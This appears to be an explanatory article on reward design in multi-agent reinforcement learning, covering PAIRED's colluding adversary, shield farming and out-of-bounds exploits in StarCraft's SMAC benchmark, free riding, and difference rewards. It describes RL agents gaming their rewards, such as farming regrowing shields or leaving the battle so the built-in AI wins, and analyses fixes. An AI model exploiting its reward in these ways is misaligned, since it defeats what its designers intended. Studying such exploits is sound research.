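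### A task-setter with an ally

PAIRED, the method whose adversary learned to help one of two learners, generates training tasks automatically. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues designed it to avoid two problems with simpler methods (*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, 2020). Random tasks do not get harder as the learner improves, and an adversary rewarded whenever the learner fails tends to set impossible tasks, such as a maze whose goal is walled off.

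PAIRED therefore trains two learners, a protagonist and an antagonist. The adversary chooses a task θ and both attempt it. If U(π, θ) is the total reward that policy π earns on the task, the payoff is

R = U(π_A, θ) − U(π_P, θ),

where π_A is the antagonist's policy and π_P the protagonist's. The adversary and the antagonist each receive R, and the protagonist receives −R. On an impossible task both learners score the same, so R is zero. The adversary does better with a task that the antagonist can do and the protagonist cannot do yet.

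The alliance between adversary and antagonist is deliberate. Dennis and colleagues prove that, at equilibrium, the protagonist's worst-case shortfall is as small as possible, but the proof assumes that its two opponents respond to it as well as a single player could. The alliance also helped in practice. Agents trained with PAIRED solved an unfamiliar labyrinth in 40 per cent of trials, against 10 per cent for agents trained by an ordinary adversary and none for agents trained on random mazes. PAIRED did worse when the researchers removed the adversary's fixed ally by treating whichever learner scored higher as the antagonist.

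### Why the adversary took sides

The trouble came when the researchers applied PAIRED to robot control and let the adversary change a joint's resistance during an episode. The payoff formula assumes that both learners face the same θ. An adversary that can tell them apart can set θ_A for the antagonist and θ_P for the protagonist, and the payoff becomes

R = U(π_A, θ_A) − U(π_P, θ_P).

The adversary can now separately maximise the first term and minimise the second. Suppose each of the two learners scores 10 at low resistance, 6 at medium and 0 at high.

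| Antagonist's resistance | Protagonist's resistance | R |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 0 |
| Medium | Medium | 0 |
| High | High | 0 |
| Low | High | 10 |

An adversary that takes sides can never earn less than it would from the best shared task, because it could still choose the same setting for both agents. Taking sides also removes its incentive to set useful tasks. If the protagonist raises its score at medium resistance from 6 to 9, R for the last row is still 10, so the adversary keeps giving the protagonist only high resistance, which it cannot handle, and the antagonist only an easy task.

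Dharna and colleagues report that the adversary appeared to apply stronger forces to the protagonist than to the antagonist, and that training in this setting did not work. They give no measurements. They suggest, but did not confirm, that the adversary could tell the two learners apart because they may have begun to move differently, so that the body's current state revealed which policy was controlling it. The antagonist might also have learned to return to states that the adversary could recognise.

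If the adversary relied only on the body's state, a protagonist that copied the antagonist exactly would meet the same resistance, and the gap would disappear. Training might never find this defence, since the protagonist does not observe the antagonist. If the adversary had some other cue, such as the order in which the learners took their turns, copying would not help.

Dennis and colleagues' robot experiment rules out favouritism in both cases. Its adversary adds forces at the joints of a simulated one-legged hopper, but it observes only the time step, and both learners receive the same forces. PAIRED kept the hopper's task solvable, whereas an ordinary adversary at full strength drove the learner's reward to zero. Dennis and colleagues do not mention the collusion, so they may have chosen this design for other reasons. Its drawback is that the adversary cannot respond to the hopper's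 movements, for instance by pushing when the hopper is off balance.

### Farming shields in StarCraft

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a benchmark in which a separate agent controls each unit and observes only what is near it. The agents fight as a team against units controlled by the game's built-in AI. SMAC has no physically simulated bodies, but its agents have the same incentives as any team with a shared reward.

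*SMAClite* (2023), which presents a lighter version of the benchmark, gives every agent 1 point for each point of health or shield the team removes, 10 for each kill and 200 for winning. The program then rescales the total, which should lie between 0 and 20. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the same bonuses for kills and winning, so researchers still use this reward.

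A team can sometimes earn more discounted reward by letting an enemy's shield regrow than by killing the enemy immediately. Suppose one enemy is left, with 100 points of health and a 50-point shield that the team has just removed. Killing it immediately earns 310 points: 100 for damage, 10 for the kill and 200 for winning the battle. If the team instead waits c steps for the shield to regrow, then removes it again and kills the enemy, the reward is worth γᶜ(50 + 310). With the discount factor of 0.99 that Samvelyan and colleagues used, waiting is better if the shield regrows within 14 steps. For a team that can kill this unit but has no hope of winning the battle, an immediate kill is worth only 110, so waiting is better for up to 37 steps. Ignoring the damage that the agents take while they wait, a weak team therefore has more reason than a strong one to let shields regrow.

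Dharna and colleagues write that the designers patched this exploit but don't say how. *SMAClite* still warns that regrowing health and shields can push the total above 20, so the patch may not have removed all the reward for repeated damage. Subtracting points when a shield regrows would remove it, because a full cycle of damage and regrowth would then earn nothing before discounting. Rewarding only damage that takes a unit below its previous lowest level would also work. The designers of one simulated football league did something similar when they rewarded only new best positions of the ball.

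Samvelyan and colleagues also offer a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, with nothing for damage, but they recommend the detailed reward for comparing methods. *JaxMARL* (2023) remakes the benchmark and, for simplicity, replaces units' shields with extra health. This also removes the opportunity to farm shields for reward.

### Leaving the fighting to the game

Agents in SMAC also exploited a reward based only on the result. Jakob Foerster, one of SMAC's designers, told Dharna and colleagues about early experiments without shaping rewards. The reward rose, and the team assumed that the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers looked at the battles, they saw that the units had run out of the area in which the agents controlled them. Control then passed to StarCraft II's built-in AI, which was good enough to win, and the agents still received the reward.

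Instead of penalising the agents for leaving, the designers changed what happened at the boundary, so that the built-in AI no longer took over.

Samvelyan and colleagues describe a similar change. In the ordinary game, an idle unit fights back automatically when attacked. They switched this off for the agents' units and left it on for the enemy's. Without the change, an agent could have done nothing and still had its unit fight. Their stated purpose was to make agents find their own tactics, and they do not mention the exploit.

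### Free riding and the difference reward

An agent can also free ride, leaving the work to its teammates. A shared reward can accidentally reinforce this, because an idle agent receives the same reward as the teammates that did the work. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each agent contributed to a shared result.

Suppose two defenders, A and B, face an attack, and the team reward G is the chance of preventing a goal. That chance is 0.8 if both defend, 0.7 if only A does, 0.6 if only B does and 0.2 if neither does. If B defends while A idles, B receives 0.6. If B idles while A defends, B receives 0.7. A learner that compares only these two experiences will rate idling above defending, although defending raises G whatever A does.

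The difference reward removes the teammate's share. For agent i it is

Dᵢ = G(all agents) − G(all agents except i).

In this example, an idle defender counts as absent.

| A | B | Team reward G | G without B | B's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defends | Defends | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Defends | Idles | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Idles | Defends | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Idles | Idles | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

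B now earns more in each row where it defends than in either row where it idles. The subtracted term does not depend on what B does, so B's best action is the same under both rewards, but it is easier to learn with the difference reward.

The difference reward can also correct a real conflict of interest. Suppose the defenders split G equally and each loses 0.15 for the effort of defending. If B is already defending, A would raise G by 0.2 by joining in but receive only 0.1, so it does better by idling. With the difference reward, A receives the full 0.2 and does better by defending.

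The main difficulty is calculating G without the agent. The program has to either rerun the match with that agent missing or inactive, or estimate the result. This is especially hard for agents with bodies, since removing one defender changes the attackers' path and the collisions that follow.

Difference rewards also give agents no credit for serving as backup. If either of two defenders could stop every attack alone, each would have a difference reward of zero while both defended, so one could quit defending without losing any reward. This is efficient while the other defender stays upright, but if it falls over, the team has no defense.

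The difference reward also does not correct a flaw in G, the shared team reward. In StarCraft, an agent that shot down an enemy's regrown shield would get full credit for the extra points.

### What centralised training achieves

Another way to assign credit is to give the training program information that the agents will not have when they act. Samvelyan and colleagues compared several such methods on SMAC. Of these, COMA is the closest to a difference reward. It holds the teammates' actions fixed and compares the value of an agent's action with the average value of all the actions open to that agent, including the one it took, weighted by how likely the agent was to choose each. If A defends and B is equally likely to defend or idle, that average is 0.75, so B gets credit of +0.05 for defending and −0.05 for idling.

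COMA did clearly worse than the other main methods, including independent learners that each treat their teammates as part of the environment. QMIX, which learns a value for each agent's actions and combines these values into an estimate for the whole team, did best overall. It won more than 95 per cent of battles in all five easy scenarios, while COMA and the independent learners did poorly in four of them. COMA learns only from fresh experience, whereas the others reuse old battles, and Samvelyan and colleagues attribute its poor results to that difference. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about COMA's method of assigning credit.

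Evidence that centralised training helps embodied agents is mixed. In hide-and-seek, where each team shared a reward, agents got past the third strategy only when the network that evaluated their situation during training had information about the whole arena. Atif and colleagues (2026) found much less benefit in experiments with two predators and two prey on a small grid, where the agents' only physical traits were limits on speed and stamina. They compared independent learners, each with its own reward, with a centralised method that summed the team's rewards and learned one value for each combination of the two members' actions.

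The centralised method did worse as both predator and prey. The difference was statistically significant in 22 of 24 comparisons on a five-by-five grid and in all 24 on an eight-by-eight grid. Its predators took up to 18.2 more steps to make their captures, and its prey survived up to 24.4 fewer steps.

In the standard version, each predator chose its own action by averaging over everything its partner might do. Having both carry out the best joint action instead helped in one situation, when they chased faster prey on the small grid with unlimited stamina. The time needed to catch the prey fell from 40.8 to 23.7 steps. On the larger grid, the same change made predators 6 to 15 per cent slower to catch prey in every setting. A likely reason is that they lacked experience there. On 80 to 94 per cent of visits to a state on the larger grid, they had never tried the joint action they rated best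 in that state, compared with 14 to 27 per cent on the small grid.

The two results are compatible because the methods centralise different parts of learning. The hide-and-seek network used extra information to evaluate a situation, but each agent still learned only its own actions. The predators that Atif and colleagues trained centrally had 25 joint actions to learn about in each state, instead of five individual ones. Atif and colleagues did not test difference rewards.

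### When individual rewards make agents selfish

Giving each agent its own reward avoids the credit assignment problem but can leave agents with no incentive to help a teammate. According to Farama's documentation for a simulated battle between two teams of 81 agents, coordination is difficult because agents receive rewards only for their own performance.

The independent predators that Atif and colleagues trained have a similar incentive. A predator earns 100 for being on the same square as a captured prey, so one that cuts off the escape route while its partner makes the catch earns nothing for it. Suppose one predator rushes at the prey. If the second also rushes, they catch it half the time and each is equally likely to make the catch. If the second blocks the far side, the first catches it 80 per cent of the time. A predator hunting alone would succeed 40 per cent of the time. Ignoring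 the small penalty for each step, the second predator's choices are worth:

| Second predator | Individual reward | Team reward | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushes | 25 | 50 | 10 |
| Blocks the far side | 0 | 80 | 40 |

Only the individual reward favours rushing, and the trained predators did tend to rush. Compared with random predators on the small grid, both trained predators were near the prey at a capture more often in 20 of 24 combinations of method and setting, but on opposite sides of it less often in 21 of 24. Atif and colleagues suggest that a conflict like this one might be responsible, though they did not measure its payoffs.

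Selfish incentives cannot be the whole explanation, because the centralised predators learned from the team's summed reward and coordinated no better. Neither kind of predator had much need for a partner either, since one predator could catch the prey alone. The researchers have built a version in which a capture requires two predators, but have not yet run it.
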